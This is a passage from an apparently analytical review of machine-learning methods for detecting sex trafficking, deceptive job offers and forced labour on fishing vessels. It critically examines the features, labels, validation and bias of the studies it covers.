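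The researchers advise caution about treating youthful language as a sign. Police commonly search for advertisements that use it, so these may be overrepresented among the cases in the files. Independent sex workers also use it. In massage advertisements, neither a disguised phone number nor a stated ethnicity was a significant sign.

If the result for disguised phone numbers holds up, software that links advertisements by phone number is least likely to extract the number from the advertisements most likely to involve trafficking.

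The study contradicted many common beliefs about signs of trafficking. Investigators have long treated phrases such as "new in town" as a sign that a trafficker is moving a victim around, but advertisements with such phrases were over 70% less likely to belong to a trafficking case (again, this probably refers to odds). Independent sex workers also travel, and saying that they are new or leaving soon helps attract clients. Advertisements offering round-the-clock availability, supposedly a sign of quotas set by a trafficker, were 10% less likely to belong to a trafficking case.

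Several other signs predicted neither trafficking nor its absence: a stated age under 23, prices, in-call or out-call work, restrictions on clients' ethnicity, screening of clients, and advertisements for more than one person. Emojis did not help predict trafficking either. The sex workers in the discussion group said they screen clients and work in pairs to stay safe.

Photographs were even less reliable signs of trafficking. Investigators named a young-looking subject as one of their main reasons for picking an advertisement, but such photographs were three to four times as common in advertisements from non-trafficking or unresolved cases as in those from trafficking cases. Combining non-trafficking and unresolved cases makes the comparison less clear, but it still doesn't support choosing advertisements this way. Lugo-Graulich and colleagues found the same pattern for visible tattoos,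 which some investigators interpret as a pimp's brand.

These results also cast doubt on expert labels. The professionals' discussion group, which included 11 police and prosecution staff and two victim advocates, usually took the failed signs as evidence of trafficking, according to the National Institute of Justice. Annotators with a similar background probably applied some of the same beliefs when labelling collections such as Trafficking10k. Developers' rules may have the same weakness. In T-Net, for instance, a cluster gets a vote for trafficking if it advertises four or more people. This condition is stricter than the one Lugo-Graulich's team tested, but it rests on the same idea.

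The study is the best available test of these signs, but its comparison group is small. In the journal sample, 76% of the advertisements came from trafficking cases, 15% were impossible to classify, and only 9% came from cases without trafficking. That leaves about 114 advertisements to represent all sex work without trafficking. The number of independent advertisers may be smaller still, because the researchers kept up to 30 advertisements from each of the largest cases, so one person's habit of disguising phone numbers could appear many times.

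The negative cases are also unusual, since each had attracted a police investigation. Sex workers whom police never investigated may write their advertisements differently. With more than 250 signs examined, a few would look significant by chance, although the four that stood out had large effects. A non-significant sign may still have a modest effect that so few negative cases could not reveal. The reversed result for movement language is therefore more informative than a null result such as that for prices. Most of the cases closed before 2019, and the advertising sites have changed since. The National Institute of Justice accepts that the results need replication with more data.

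### Bias in the Memex classifier

Hundman and colleagues found that a classifier can also learn signs that nobody intended. Their positive examples came from a few police contacts in particular places. They had few confirmed negatives, so they drew groups of advertisements at random from the whole collection and assumed these were negative because trafficking is relatively rare. Some were presumably positive, but the larger problem was that the positive and negative sets differed in ways unrelated to coercion.

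If most positive examples came from cities where the researchers had police contacts, and the negative examples came from everywhere, a classifier could do well by recognising the names of those cities. It would then give high scores to independent sex workers there and low scores to trafficking victims elsewhere. A test set collected the same way would not reveal the mistake.

The researchers used the source website to show how to check for such a bias. Of 320,957 positive advertisements, 51.6% came from Backpage, compared with 44.8% of 280,094 negative ones. A chi-squared test gave a probability below 0.00001 that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large. With about 600,000 advertisements, even a trivial difference would pass this test, so the size of the gap, about seven percentage points, is more informative. The gap is not huge, but a classifier can combine many like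 it.

Duplicate texts and group sizes also caused problems. A model may memorise accidental patterns if copies of a text appear in both the positive and negative sets. Copies in both the training and test data inflate the model's test score, because it has already seen those texts. Positive groups could also differ in size from the random ones, so a model might learn only that large groups are suspicious.

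Hundman and colleagues proposed several corrections:

- They drew more presumed negatives, chosen to match the positives in features such as location, website and group size, so that these no longer separated the two sets.
- Where matching was difficult, they could delete the biased information, for example by removing place names. This works only if the software finds nearly all of them.
- They grouped related advertisements first, to keep duplicates from ending up on both sides of a split between training and test data.
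- They preferred simpler models, in which a person can see which words raise the score, to deep neural networks.

The paper gives no accuracy figures from before or after these corrections, so readers cannot tell how much of the original performance came from bias. Matching also addresses only the differences someone thought to check.

Police had asked for specific clues in place of a single score, so the researchers also began adding indicators such as movement between cities, risky services and several women in one advertisement to DIG, a search system used by more than 200 US law enforcement agencies. Investigators can question a specific clue more easily than an unexplained score, but the clue can still mislead them. When Lugo-Graulich's team later tested signs against closed cases, language about movement was associated with a lower likelihood of trafficking, and advertising several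 people did not predict it either way.

### Whether it is enough to rank leads

Giommoni and Ikwu conclude that no study of advertisements can identify trafficking or estimate how many sex workers are under someone's control. Several papers nevertheless use the word "detection" in their titles. An advertisement could suggest that a woman is underage, refer to her in the third person, and have the same phone number and wording as other advertisements, but these signs together would still not prove that anyone coerced her. Advertisements can also be false. For example, a woman may offer unprotected sex to attract clients and refuse it when they arrive. An advertised price also does not show how much of the money she keeps.

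They also criticise the choice of signs. One research team treated a link to an outside website as suspicious because it suggested "a more elaborate organization". Its source was an earlier study that cited unspecified advice from police experts. Another study counted poor English as a sign without saying how poor it had to be, so nobody can repeat the measurement. A third counted any mention of ethnicity or nationality and gave no reason. Yet a stated ethnicity was one of the four signs that predicted trafficking in the American cases. The criticism of the method was fair, but a sign chosen for no good reason can still be informative, and only a comparison with known cases can show whether it is.

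The usual reply is that the tools only rank leads and investigators establish the facts. Giommoni and Ikwu largely accept this, and propose counting the signs in each advertisement and looking first at the advertisements with the most signs. Lugo-Graulich and Meyer likewise recommend using advertisements to narrow an investigation. The survivors they consulted insisted that nobody should conclude from an advertisement alone that trafficking is taking place.

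This answers the complaint that advertisements cannot prove trafficking, but a ranking still has to put the right advertisements near the top. A simple count gives a point for frequent movement, although movement language pointed away from trafficking in the American cases. It also gives a point for in-call work, which did not predict trafficking in those cases, and none for a disguised phone number. Investigators who followed such a ranking could spend their time on independent sex workers who travel, harming both those workers and the investigation. The four signs from the American study might produce a better ranking, but the researchers tested them on cases that police had already found. A proper test would take advertisements from the open market, follow up random samples of those with high and low scores, and establish what had happened to the people advertised.

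Advertisements are more reliable as evidence when an investigation starts from something else, such as a tip, a missing person or a phone number seized in an arrest. The investigator then needs to find advertisements connected with a particular person, so it does not matter whether "new in town" predicts trafficking in general. Hundman and colleagues credit DIG and other Memex tools with a part in at least three prosecutions within a year, including one in San Francisco that ended in a sentence of 97 years to life. They do not separate the benefit of searching from that of risk scores or indicators.

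## Detecting deceptive job offers

Deceptive recruitment means attracting workers with false promises about a job, such as its pay, location or type of work. A job advertisement appears before the worker has borrowed money, travelled or handed over a passport, so a warning can still prevent the harm, whereas a sex advertisement usually appears after recruitment, when coercion may already have begun. Global Issues' *Forced online scams* (2026) reports that criminals use offers of work abroad to traffic hundreds of thousands of people a year into online scam operations alone.

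### Warning applicants in time

*Investigating Human Trafficking Recruitment Online* (Moyo, Gunes and Jirotka, 2025) describes a charity in an unnamed African country that warns people about suspicious job offers. Its investigators look for suspicious posts in job groups on a social media site. They look up the company and the phone number, compare the pay with normal rates, and ring the recruiter while posing as applicants. If they remain suspicious, they phone people who responded to the post, explain their concerns and leave the decision to them. The charity cannot keep up with the number of posts, so software that chose which ones to check first would help. However, financial scams use very similar advertisements, and investigators find it hard to tell them apart from trafficking.

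A warning is only useful if people act on it. J-PAL's *Empowering Female Migrant Workers to Access Quality Overseas Placement Services in Indonesia* summarises a randomised trial in 400 villages, in some of which women received report cards rating local recruitment agencies by name, based on surveys of returned migrants. Compared with general material alone, adding the report cards lowered migration by 4.8 percentage points, almost entirely because fewer women used agencies that were not on the card. Women who still migrated were 10 percentage points more likely to sign a contract. However, none of the information packages significantly changed migration compared with villages that received nothing.

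General advice has worked less well. Zimmerman, Mak and colleagues (2021), in *Human Trafficking*, evaluated training for prospective migrants in Nepal, India and Bangladesh over five years and found that it did not achieve the intended gains in knowledge and empowerment. Many participants in Nepal had no firm plans to migrate. The two programmes differed in many ways, but the results suggest that people benefit more from information about a particular agency or offer they are considering. A flag on an advertisement could provide such information, although neither study tested software warnings.

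### Advertisements from forced-labour cases

The 164 deceptive advertisements that Siraj and colleagues used came from the files of two charities, Causeway in the United Kingdom and Migration Dristi in Nepal and Bangladesh. In each case, a victim had answered the advertisement and got a job that then showed ILO indicators of forced labour. The researchers did not see the files, so they relied on the charities' judgement, as they did for the 300 advertisements from vetted employers. The collection covers nine countries of origin and 21 industries.

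Siraj and colleagues draw on signalling theory, which economists developed to explain how people judge qualities they cannot see. A signal is credible if it is harder for a low-quality sender to produce. Job advertisements are weak signals, because a dishonest recruiter can easily copy an honest one's promises. The study predicted that software could still tell them apart by features that take skill or money to fake, such as professional vocabulary and good pictures.

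The software extracts the text from each advertisement in English, Hindi, Urdu or Bangla and computes 922 features:

- 60 text features, including readability, grammar errors, emotional words and mentions of visas, accommodation or WhatsApp;
- 94 image features, such as colour, sharpness, texture and recognisable objects;
- 768 numbers from the language model BERT, which together represent the meaning of the text.

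The most influential feature was the Coleman–Liau index, a standard readability formula for English:

score = 0.0588 × letters per 100 words − 0.296 × sentences per 100 words − 15.8

An invented advertisement with 400 letters and 10 sentences per 100 words scores about 5, roughly the reading level of an American fifth-grader. One with 550 letters and 5 sentences per 100 words scores about 15. Deceptive advertisements scored much lower on average, while spelling errors did not differ significantly. This fits the theory, since anyone can run a spellchecker. But Siraj and colleagues acknowledge that a recruiter can now use a chatbot to improve the vocabulary just as easily. The charities collected the deceptive advertisements between April 2022 and April 2024, so the strongest feature may already be less useful.

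The researchers compared three classifiers. Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. A random forest lets many decision trees vote, and XGBoost builds trees in sequence so that each one corrects earlier errors. All three learned from 371 advertisements, plus artificial deceptive examples that the researchers made by blending real ones. The other 93 advertisements, 33 of them deceptive, served as the test set. These are the results with all 922 features:

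| Classifier | Deceptive, flagged | Deceptive, missed | Legitimate, flagged | Legitimate, not flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 29 | 4 | 0 | 60 | 100% | 88% |
| Random forest | 29 | 4 | 1 | 59 | 97% | 88% |
| XGBoost | 28 | 5 | 1 | 59 | 97% | 85% |

These results are good, but the test was small. Even with no false positives among 60 legitimate advertisements, the true false-positive rate could plausibly be as high as 5%.

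Siraj and colleagues also tested smaller sets of features. They compared the models by ROC AUC, which here is the probability that a random deceptive advertisement scores higher than a random legitimate one. Logistic regression on 22 keyword features alone reached 0.867. The best image-only model reached 0.866, and the best text-only model reached 0.967. XGBoost with text and image features but no BERT numbers reached 0.992. The full set of features scored only slightly higher, at 0.994, so the researchers built their prototype screening tool on the text and image features, whose influence on a score is easier to explain.

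That version caught all 33 deceptive advertisements in the test. Its reported F1 score of 0.943 implies that it also flagged four of the 60 legitimate ones, a false-positive rate of nearly 7%. At that rate, most flags would be wrong on a job board where few offers are deceptive.

The researchers then simulated an analyst who reviews the 93 test advertisements from most to least suspicious. They compared the prototype's ranking with one based on a simple count of suspicious keywords and with random order.

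| | Prototype | Keyword count | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive advertisements found in the first 33 reviews | 30 | 16 | about 12 |
| Reviews needed to find 90% of them | 32 | 79 | 83 |
| Reviews needed to find all of them | 37 | 89 | 91 |

By this measure, the prototype cuts the work needed to find 90% of cases by a factor of about 2.5. But the keyword count is a poor comparison because it adds points for mentions of money and urgent language, which were both more common in the legitimate advertisements (68.0% against 47.6% for money, 38.0% against 27.4% for urgency). The logistic regression on keywords would have been a fairer comparison because it could give such words negative weights.

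### Visa terms and the comparison group

Visa or sponsorship terms appeared in 48.8% of the deceptive advertisements and 3.7% of the legitimate ones. Work permits were mentioned in 28.7% of the deceptive advertisements and none of the legitimate ones. Risk-keyword density and the mention of a visa were the prototype's second and third most influential features, so the prototype may have learned partly to detect offers aimed at migrants, whether or not they are deceptive.

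Siraj and colleagues say they chose legitimate advertisements from the same industries, geographic routes and skill levels to avoid this kind of spurious pattern. They also argue that the visa terms reflect something real, since a recruiter who needs migrants would lose that audience by not mentioning visas. However, they explain the gap by saying that the legitimate employers were advertising domestic jobs. This is hard to reconcile with matching by route, because an honest employer who hires a Nepali worker for a job abroad also has to deal with visas. Some honest employers may mention visas only later in hiring, but the paper does not break down the routes for each group, so the question remains open.

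Deleting the visa words would not fully solve the problem, because pictures can reveal migration too. The image-only model did fairly well without any keywords, so the advertisements do differ in other ways, but the software recognised aeroplanes in 4.9% of the deceptive advertisements and in none of the legitimate ones.

A better test would use advertisements from honest employers who recruit abroad for the same low-paid jobs. If the model flagged many of these, it would be of little use to the migrants who most need it. Siraj and colleagues call for legitimate examples that are harder to distinguish from deceptive ones, and warn that honest small employers may write simply and use poor pictures. They recommend that a high score lead to further checks rather than automatic removal.

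### Phone numbers shared with escort sites

Case files are scarce, so Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (*The Trafficker's Pitch*, 2026) used a proxy label that they could apply to tens of thousands of advertisements. They started with 96 job advertisements on Craigslist, an American classified advertising site. These led them to ten Chinese- and Russian-language job boards for work in the United States, and to an escort site that listed the same phone number as one of the job advertisements. They collected the advertisements on these sites and searched Google for the phone numbers in them.

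A job advertisement counted as risky if its phone number also appeared on an escort site, and as safe otherwise. The final collection had 2,816 risky and 83,025 safe advertisements.

As with sex advertisements, a shared number does not show coercion. A massage parlour that openly tells applicants about sexual services could get the risky label. A restaurant that traps its workers through debt would be labelled safe if its number never appeared on an escort site. This is a large gap, because forced labour made up 38% of the trafficking detected worldwide in 2024, almost as much as sexual exploitation (40%), according to Global Issues' *Digital tools fuel a new era of human trafficking, UN report reveals* (2026). Many of the advertisements labelled safe listed no phone number, so they could not have received the risky label.

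Zhou and colleagues removed phone numbers from the advertisement texts, trained several kinds of classifier, and combined their votes to classify each advertisement. The paper reports 99% precision and 94% recall on risky advertisements for the combined system in its text, but 96% precision and 99% recall in its results table. The individual classifiers were right 87% to 91% of the time on a sample with equal numbers of risky and safe advertisements. Risky advertisements made up about 3% of the full collection, so precision on a real job board would probably be lower than in these tests.

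The classifiers may also have learned shortcuts. Ten of the 20 websites in the data contributed only risky advertisements, because the researchers had found these pages by searching for risky numbers. Before duplicates were removed, these sites supplied 44% of all risky posts. A classifier could score well by recognising these sites' usual style, much as the Memex classifier could have learned to recognise particular cities.

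When Zhou and colleagues applied the combined system to their whole collection, it marked 9,558 of 16,041 massage job advertisements as risky. Those 9,558 made up nearly nine in ten of the roughly 11,000 advertisements it marked, so the system may largely be detecting massage jobs.

To check the labels, human coders read 420 advertisements and looked for signs of trafficking such as vague duties, promises of high pay and requests to make contact outside the website. They found at least one sign in 239 of the 250 advertisements labelled risky (95.6%) and in 9 of the 170 labelled safe (5.3%). Zhou and colleagues describe this as preliminary support for their labels.

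The audit shows that the two groups of advertisements differ in their wording, but not what happened to anyone who took the jobs, because nobody traced the workers. Zhou and colleagues took their indicators from *"Spotting the signs" of trafficking recruitment online* (Volodko, Cockbain and Kleinberg, 2020), which reported at least one indicator in 98.4% of 430 advertisements on a Lithuanian site for work abroad. Volodko and colleagues concluded that some indicators may simply be normal features of that job market. If the coders in the American audit had applied the indicators as broadly, they would probably have found at least one in most of the safe advertisements too.

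The audit is also partly circular, because an advertisement needs a phone number to be labelled risky, and a request to phone the recruiter could count as contact outside the website. It would be more informative to ask workers who answered a sample of both risky and safe advertisements whether the job matched the offer and whether they had been free to leave.

### Searching for rare recruitment posts

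Ramchandani, Bastani and Wyatt (2025), in *Unmasking Human Trafficking Risk in Commercial Sex Supply Chains with Machine Learning*, also linked recruitment to sex sales, but looked for contradictions between the two. If the contact details in an offer of modelling work also appear in sex advertisements, the offer was probably deceptive. This proxy is closer to the legal definition of trafficking than a shared phone number alone because it includes both recruitment and a likely deception. It does not show whether anyone took the job and was exploited.

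In a talk about the project, Bastani described a collection of about 14 million posts from four adult services websites over roughly a year. Only about one post in 2,000 concerned recruitment, so an expert who labelled 20,000 random posts would find around ten. The researchers therefore worked in stages:

1. They compiled a vocabulary of recruitment terms from past cases and conversations with experts, and used software to find related words.
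2. They used these words to select likely posts, which an expert then labelled. About 22% of the posts in this first set were about recruitment, but they covered only three kinds of offer: modelling, massage and escort work.
3. They trained a neural network on the labelled posts and continued with active learning, in which the model's uncertainty determines which posts the expert labels next. They also gave priority to posts from places and possible routes about which they knew little.
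4. They linked recruitment posts to sex advertisements through contact details such as phone numbers and websites.

Active learning lowered the share of recruitment posts in the labelled set to 14% but raised the number of kinds of offer to more than 25, some of them new to the project's partners. The model's performance levelled off after about 50,000 labelled posts, a small fraction of the collection. Ramchandani and colleagues report that, in simulations, accounting for places and routes improved the search for risky connections and for different recruitment tactics.

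In one example from the talk, the phone number in a modelling offer also appeared in more than a hundred sex advertisements across four countries. Recruitment was relatively more common in smaller and poorer places, while sex sales were concentrated in large cities. If this is right, police operations and outreach in big cities would miss many people while a warning could still help them. But the posts were all in English and came from adult sites that police already considered suspicious, so the pattern may not hold for people who find work through ordinary job boards.

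*Unmasking Human Trafficking* (2025), a press release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, says the models flag deceptive advertisements "with high accuracy" and link them to known trafficking networks. The study's abstract describes the deceptive posts more cautiously, as proxies for trafficking risk.

The routes need similarly careful interpretation, because each one connects a place where someone recruits with a place where the same contact details appear in sex advertisements. A route can therefore appear on the map even if nobody has travelled it. Some routes matched what police expected, such as recruitment in the American Midwest and sales on the coasts. Others did not, including a large flow from Australia to the United States that Bastani said the researchers did not yet know was real.

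## Inferring forced labour from the movements of fishing vessels

A fisher who accepts a deceptive job offer may spend months at sea, where inspectors and charities cannot reach him. *Satellites can reveal global extent of forced labor* (McDonald, Costello and colleagues, 2021) was the first attempt to find vessels using forced labour worldwide from their movements. As a proxy for forced labour, the researchers used reports that named a vessel and described at least one of the ILO's eleven indicators of forced labour. Joo and colleagues later rebuilt the model with more cases. Both teams used data from Global Fishing Watch, an organisation that tracks fishing vessels and publishes the results.

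### From radio signal to features

Ships use the Automatic Identification System (AIS) to broadcast their identity, position, speed and course by radio, and satellites pick up the signals. AIS began as a way to avoid collisions, according to *Hot spots of unseen fishing vessels*. Ships typically report their position every 30 seconds to six minutes, as *Maritime Vessel Tracking* (2025) explains. But many vessels do not have to carry AIS, and crews can switch it off.

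Global Fishing Watch's software infers a vessel's activity from its positions. For most gear types, a neural network identifies when the vessel is fishing. For squid jiggers, which catch squid at night with lines and lights, a simple rule is enough. A jigger is counted as fishing if it is more than 10 nautical miles from shore and moves at under 1.5 knots for more than four hours at night. A second network estimates details missing from ship registries, such as engine power and crew size. McDonald and colleagues had a registered crew size for only 16% of their vessel-years, so some of their data are themselves predictions.

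To choose features, the researchers read investigative journalism and interviewed experts at charities about the signs they would look for. They chose 27 that they could calculate for each vessel and year. The main ideas behind these features are below, along with innocent explanations for the same behaviour.

| Feature | Possible link to forced labour | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Long voyages and few port visits | Workers cannot leave or complain, and inspectors cannot board | The fishing grounds are far away |
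| Many fishing hours per day | Excessive overtime | The crew works in shifts |
| Meetings with other vessels at sea | Food, fuel, catch or workers change hands out of sight | Meeting a supply ship saves a trip to port |
| Gaps in the AIS signal | The captain is hiding the vessel's location | Satellites receive signals poorly in crowded waters |

Distant fishing is also suspect for an economic reason. Joo and colleagues cite an estimate that most of the high-seas grounds now fished would be unprofitable without low labour costs and government subsidies. But subsidies could keep a vessel in business without coercion.

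In *Revealing global risks of labor abuse and illegal, unreported, and unregulated fishing*, Selig, Nakayama and colleagues (2022) asked experts which ports they associated with abuse and combined the answers with AIS records of more than 8.7 million fishing trips. Vessels with a higher estimated risk of labour abuse stayed in port for less time, according to Stanford Center for Ocean Solutions' *New study reveals extent of labor abuse and illegal fishing risks*. This is consistent with port avoidance, but the risk estimates rest on expert opinion, so they do not confirm that crews on those vessels were in forced labour.

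The reports that McDonald and colleagues collected mostly described abusive conditions, restricted movement and isolation. Only one mentioned debt bondage. A model trained on such cases may miss a fisher who makes ordinary trips but cannot quit until he has paid off a recruiter.

### Learning without confirmed negatives

McDonald and colleagues found reports of forced labour on 193 vessels, but only 58 of these transmitted enough AIS data, and 35 of the 58 were refrigerated cargo ships. They usually did not know when the abuse had happened, so they assumed it took place in the year before the report. This gave them 22 positive vessel-years (21 in some parts of the paper) and 66,314 of unknown status. The data covered 16,261 squid jiggers, trawlers (which tow nets) and longliners (which set long lines of baited hooks) between 2012 and 2018.

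If a program treated all 66,314 vessel-years as negative, it would learn to reject any offender that nobody had reported. The researchers reduced this problem with a form of positive-unlabelled learning called bagging:

1. They put all the known positives in a "bag" with an equal number of unlabelled vessel-years, chosen at random.
2. They trained a random forest of 1,000 decision trees to tell the two groups apart.
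3. They repeated this with 100 bags. Each bag probably contained some unreported offenders, but usually different ones, so no single mislabelled vessel had much influence.
4. They averaged the 100 scores for each vessel-year.
5. They set a threshold and called every vessel-year above it "high-risk".

Since they could not calculate precision, they chose the threshold with a score that needs only known positives:

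modified F1 = recall² ÷ share of all vessel-years flagged

If the reported vessels are typical of all offenders, precision equals recall × prevalence ÷ share flagged. The modified F1, which is recall² ÷ share flagged, therefore equals recall × precision ÷ prevalence. Prevalence is unknown but is the same at every threshold, so the threshold with the highest modified F1 also has the highest product of recall and precision. For example, a recall of 92% with 20% of vessels flagged gives 0.92² ÷ 0.20 = 4.2. A lower threshold that caught every known positive but flagged 40% would score 1² ÷ 0.40 = 2.5.

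To estimate recall, the researchers split the data into ten groups and tested the model on each group after training it on the other nine. They kept vessels from the same news source in the same group because such vessels probably behave alike. Average recall was 92%, but each test group had only about two positives.

McDonald and colleagues classified between 14% and 26% of the vessels (2,300 to 4,200) as high-risk in at least one year, depending on how long they assumed the abuse had lasted. They estimated that 57,000 to 100,000 people worked on these vessels, counting whole crews rather than confirmed victims.

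The researchers consider the result conservative because many vessels lack AIS, and because unreported offenders in the unlabelled group make it harder for the model to learn what distinguishes offenders from other vessels. Vessels without AIS could make the true total higher than the estimate, but that does not show how many of the flagged vessels do not use forced labour, and the researchers accept that some will not.

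### The dispute over validation

Swartz, Cisneros-Montemayor and three colleagues (2021) objected in *AIS-based profiling of fishing vessels falls short as a "proof of concept"*, a letter to the journal. They had strong reservations about the small dataset, the assumptions and the validation, and urged the researchers to consider how the work could misinform policy.

In *Reply to Swartz et al*, McDonald, Costello and colleagues said that they had spent over a year looking for reported cases and had searched without success for a public list of vessels free of forced labour. They defended rotating test groups as a suitable method for small datasets. They noted that between about 52% and 85% of large fishing vessels carry AIS, as do about 80% of vessels fishing on the high seas. On the assumptions, they said they were trying to predict forced labour, not explain its causes. They shared the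 concern that biased training data could lead to unjustified action, and called for further tests with new data.

The reply explains well why the researchers had no confirmed negatives, but it does not solve the validation problem. The test vessels came from the same kinds of journalists and charities as the training vessels. If reporters concentrate on large longliners far from shore, a model that flags most such vessels will also flag the test vessels. Engine power, which mainly reflects a vessel's size, was among the model's four most important features. This could be because forced labour is concentrated on vessels of a certain size, or because reporters investigated those vessels more often.

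The reply also confirms that nobody can derive a probability from the label "high-risk", although a port inspector could easily read it as one.

### An upper bound on the share of positives

Joo and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the first model, tried to fix its technical problems. They said its threshold was biased, and noted that nobody had checked whether the model was fair across flags and gear types. They collected 358 reports in 11 languages and matched 72 of them to AIS data, more than tripling the number of positives. They also added data up to 2020 and a fourth gear type, purse seiners, which surround a school of fish with a net.

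They again trained random forests on bags with equal numbers of positive and unlabelled vessel-years. This time they split the data into five groups and used ten bags for each split. They ran this process from three random starting points, so each vessel-year received 30 test scores, which they averaged.

The new threshold relies on an equation that treats the unlabelled vessel-years as a mixture:

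fᵤ(x) = α fₚ(x) + (1 − α) fₙ(x)

Here x stands for a vessel's features, and fᵤ, fₚ and fₙ describe how common those features are among unlabelled, positive and negative vessel-years. The unknown share of unlabelled vessel-years that are positive is α. An unlabelled vessel-year with features x is therefore positive with probability α fₚ(x) ÷ fᵤ(x).

The data show fᵤ and fₚ but not fₙ, so many values of α are possible. However, no probability can exceed 1, which limits how large α can be. The same reasoning works if x is a single score from the model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the scores look like this:

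| Score | Share of known positives | Share of unlabelled | Unlabelled ÷ positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 60% | 6.0 |
| Middle | 30% | 22% | 0.73 |
| High | 60% | 18% | 0.30 |

If 40% of the unlabelled vessel-years were positive, and 60% of those had high scores, then positives with high scores would make up 0.40 × 0.60 = 24% of the unlabelled group. But only 18% of the group has high scores, so 40% is impossible. The largest possible α is the smallest ratio in the last column, 0.30. At that value, every unlabelled vessel-year with a high score would have to be positive. Any smaller α, even zero, also fits the numbers.

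Real scores do not fall into three neat groups, so Joo and colleagues estimated smooth curves for both sets of scores and used a function to look for the limit:

D(α) = α − average over unlabelled cases of the smaller of α fₚ ÷ fᵤ and 1

For any possible α, the average probability equals α, so D is zero. Above the limit, some of the calculated probabilities exceed 1 and the formula caps them at 1, so D rises. In the invented example, D(0.30) is 0 and D(0.40) is 0.40 − (0.04 + 0.12 + 0.18) = 0.06. With real data the rise is gradual, and the program finds the sharpest upward bend. Joo and colleagues found this bend at α = 0.28.

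They then set the threshold so that the model flagged about 28% of vessel-years. The share flagged is therefore not separate evidence for the estimate. The 28% is also an upper limit on the share of positives, not a best guess.

Even this upper bound holds only if unreported offenders have scores similar to those of reported vessels, because the curve for positives comes from reported vessels. If many unreported offenders are coastal trawlers with low scores, the true share could be above 28%. Joo and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure or correct this reporting bias.

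### How much depends on the gear

The model flagged 89% of the reported positives when it had not trained on them. It also cleared 98% of the vessel-years that government inspectors had certified as meeting ILO standards for work in fishing. The results by gear type are less impressive. The numbers of positives found in the table are calculated from the published recall rates.

| Gear | All vessel-years | Share flagged | Known positives | Found by the model |
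|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longliners | 20,927 | 79% | 40 | 40 (100%) |
| Squid jiggers | 6,036 | 93% | 14 | 14 (100%) |
| Purse seiners | 5,317 | 63% | 7 | 5 (71%) |
| Trawlers | 75,101 | 6% | 11 | 5 (46%) |
| Total | 107,381 | 28% | 72 | 64 (89%) |

The much simpler rule of flagging every vessel except trawlers would have done almost as well as the model. It would have found 61 of the 72 known positives (85%), cleared all the certified vessels, and flagged 30% of vessel-years. The model found three more positives with about 2,500 fewer flags. Most of its measured performance could therefore come from differences in the gear vessels use.

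The model found all 14 positive squid jiggers, but it flagged nearly every squid jigger in the data. If it had picked 93% of them at random, it would have had more than a one in three chance of finding all 14. A port inspector can therefore learn very little about a particular squid jigger from a flag. The model did only slightly better than chance on purse seiners.

The results for longliners are better evidence that the model learned something beyond gear type. It flagged 79% of them, including all 40 positives, which a random selection of that size would almost never do, although some positives came from the same reports and may resemble each other. The model missed more than half of the positives among trawlers, but it flagged known positives at about eight times the rate for trawlers overall. A flag may therefore be most useful for trawlers, even though they had the lowest recall, but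 11 positives are too few to be sure.

The test on certified vessels adds little evidence that the model is accurate. All 53 vessels were trawlers registered outside Asia. The model cleared 52 of them, but it clears 94% of all trawlers, so on average it would clear about 50 of 53 trawlers picked at random. The test also doesn't measure how often the model wrongly flags longliners or squid jiggers, which together account for about three quarters of its flags.

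Joo and colleagues could not fully test whether the model is fair to Asian vessels, which make up 82% of the known positives. Recall was similar for vessels registered in Asia (88%) and elsewhere (92%), so the model does not appear to overlook non-Asian offenders. But it could still wrongly flag Asian vessels more often than others, and they had no certified Asian vessels with which to check this. They say they would need confirmed negatives from more regions and gear types.

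The reported confidence level is above 80% for 94% of the classifications. This measures how consistently the 30 scores fall on the same side of the threshold. If all 30 forests learned the same bias from the reports, their scores could be consistent and still wrong.

### Revisions and use by inspectors

Global Fishing Watch has continued to revise the model. In its undated interview *In Conversation with Rocío Joo*, Joo says the latest version correctly classified more than 90% of both reported and certified vessels. She does not break these figures down by gear, so it is unclear whether the certified group now includes longliners or squid jiggers.

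Joo also describes a second model, still in development, for analysing networks of vessels that meet at sea. Some vessels make forced labour possible by bringing food and fuel, collecting the catch or moving workers. If vessel A met vessel B, and B met a vessel reported for forced labour, then A is two steps from a reported case. This could reveal a supply ship that serves many abusive employers, but A and B may simply have bought fuel from the same tanker.

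Parts of this work are already public in Global Fishing Watch's *IUU Fishing Risk Insights Dataset Release*, which offers eleven indicators of illegal, unreported and unregulated (IUU) fishing. They include the number of meetings with vessels reported for forced labour, the number of steps to the nearest such vessel, the length of voyages, and suspected cases of crews disabling AIS. The dataset does not combine the indicators into a forced-labour score. An inspector can check them more easily than the output of 30 random forests, but the dataset does not establish how well any of them predicts forced labour.

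In October, Global Fishing Watch's *Version 5 Data Pipeline Release* (2026) introduced new models for detecting fishing and classifying vessels. The labour model's features include fishing hours and gear type, so its results on the old data may not hold for the new data.

There is no clear evidence that port inspectors use the forced-labour classifications. According to Global Seafood Alliance's *By casting light on vessels that disable their tracking devices*, Global Fishing Watch designed a search tool for port inspectors, Vessel Viewer, that shows a vessel's past activities, and several countries tested a prototype. When Joo gave the interview, Global Fishing Watch was still working on adding labour information to the tool.

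Inspectors may also hesitate to rely on the model. In Global Fishing Watch's *A Call for Collaboration to Tackle Forced Labor in Fishing*, written before the 2023 revision, the former crewing agent John Maefiti doubted that inspectors would trust it enough, since they would still need hard evidence. Maefiti added that port inspections in the Pacific concentrate on the catch, not the crew. Joo describes a "near-total absence" of labour inspections in fisheries. In *Asia excels at tracking fishing vessels but fails those on board*, Putranto (2026), writing from inside Indonesia's fisheries ministry, complains that governments have become much better at monitoring vessels than at protecting the people who work on them.

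This shortage also makes the model hard to check. No published study appears to compare the vessels it flags with the findings of labour inspections, including in 2025 and 2026. *IUU+DB* (2026) could provide more positive examples. It used language models to extract 8,435 incidents of illegal fishing, seafood fraud and labour abuse from 2,472 news sources. But English-speaking countries are heavily represented, and vessels that no journalist investigates would still be missing.

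Researchers could at least use new reports of abuse to test the model's predictions. In April 2026, the International Transport Workers' Federation identified 80 cases of labour abuse linked to 72 vessels, as Putranto reports. Researchers could score these vessels using only AIS data from before the reports, then compare them with other vessels of the same gear and size. If the reported vessels did not score higher, the model's scores would probably reflect the type of ship rather than forced labour.

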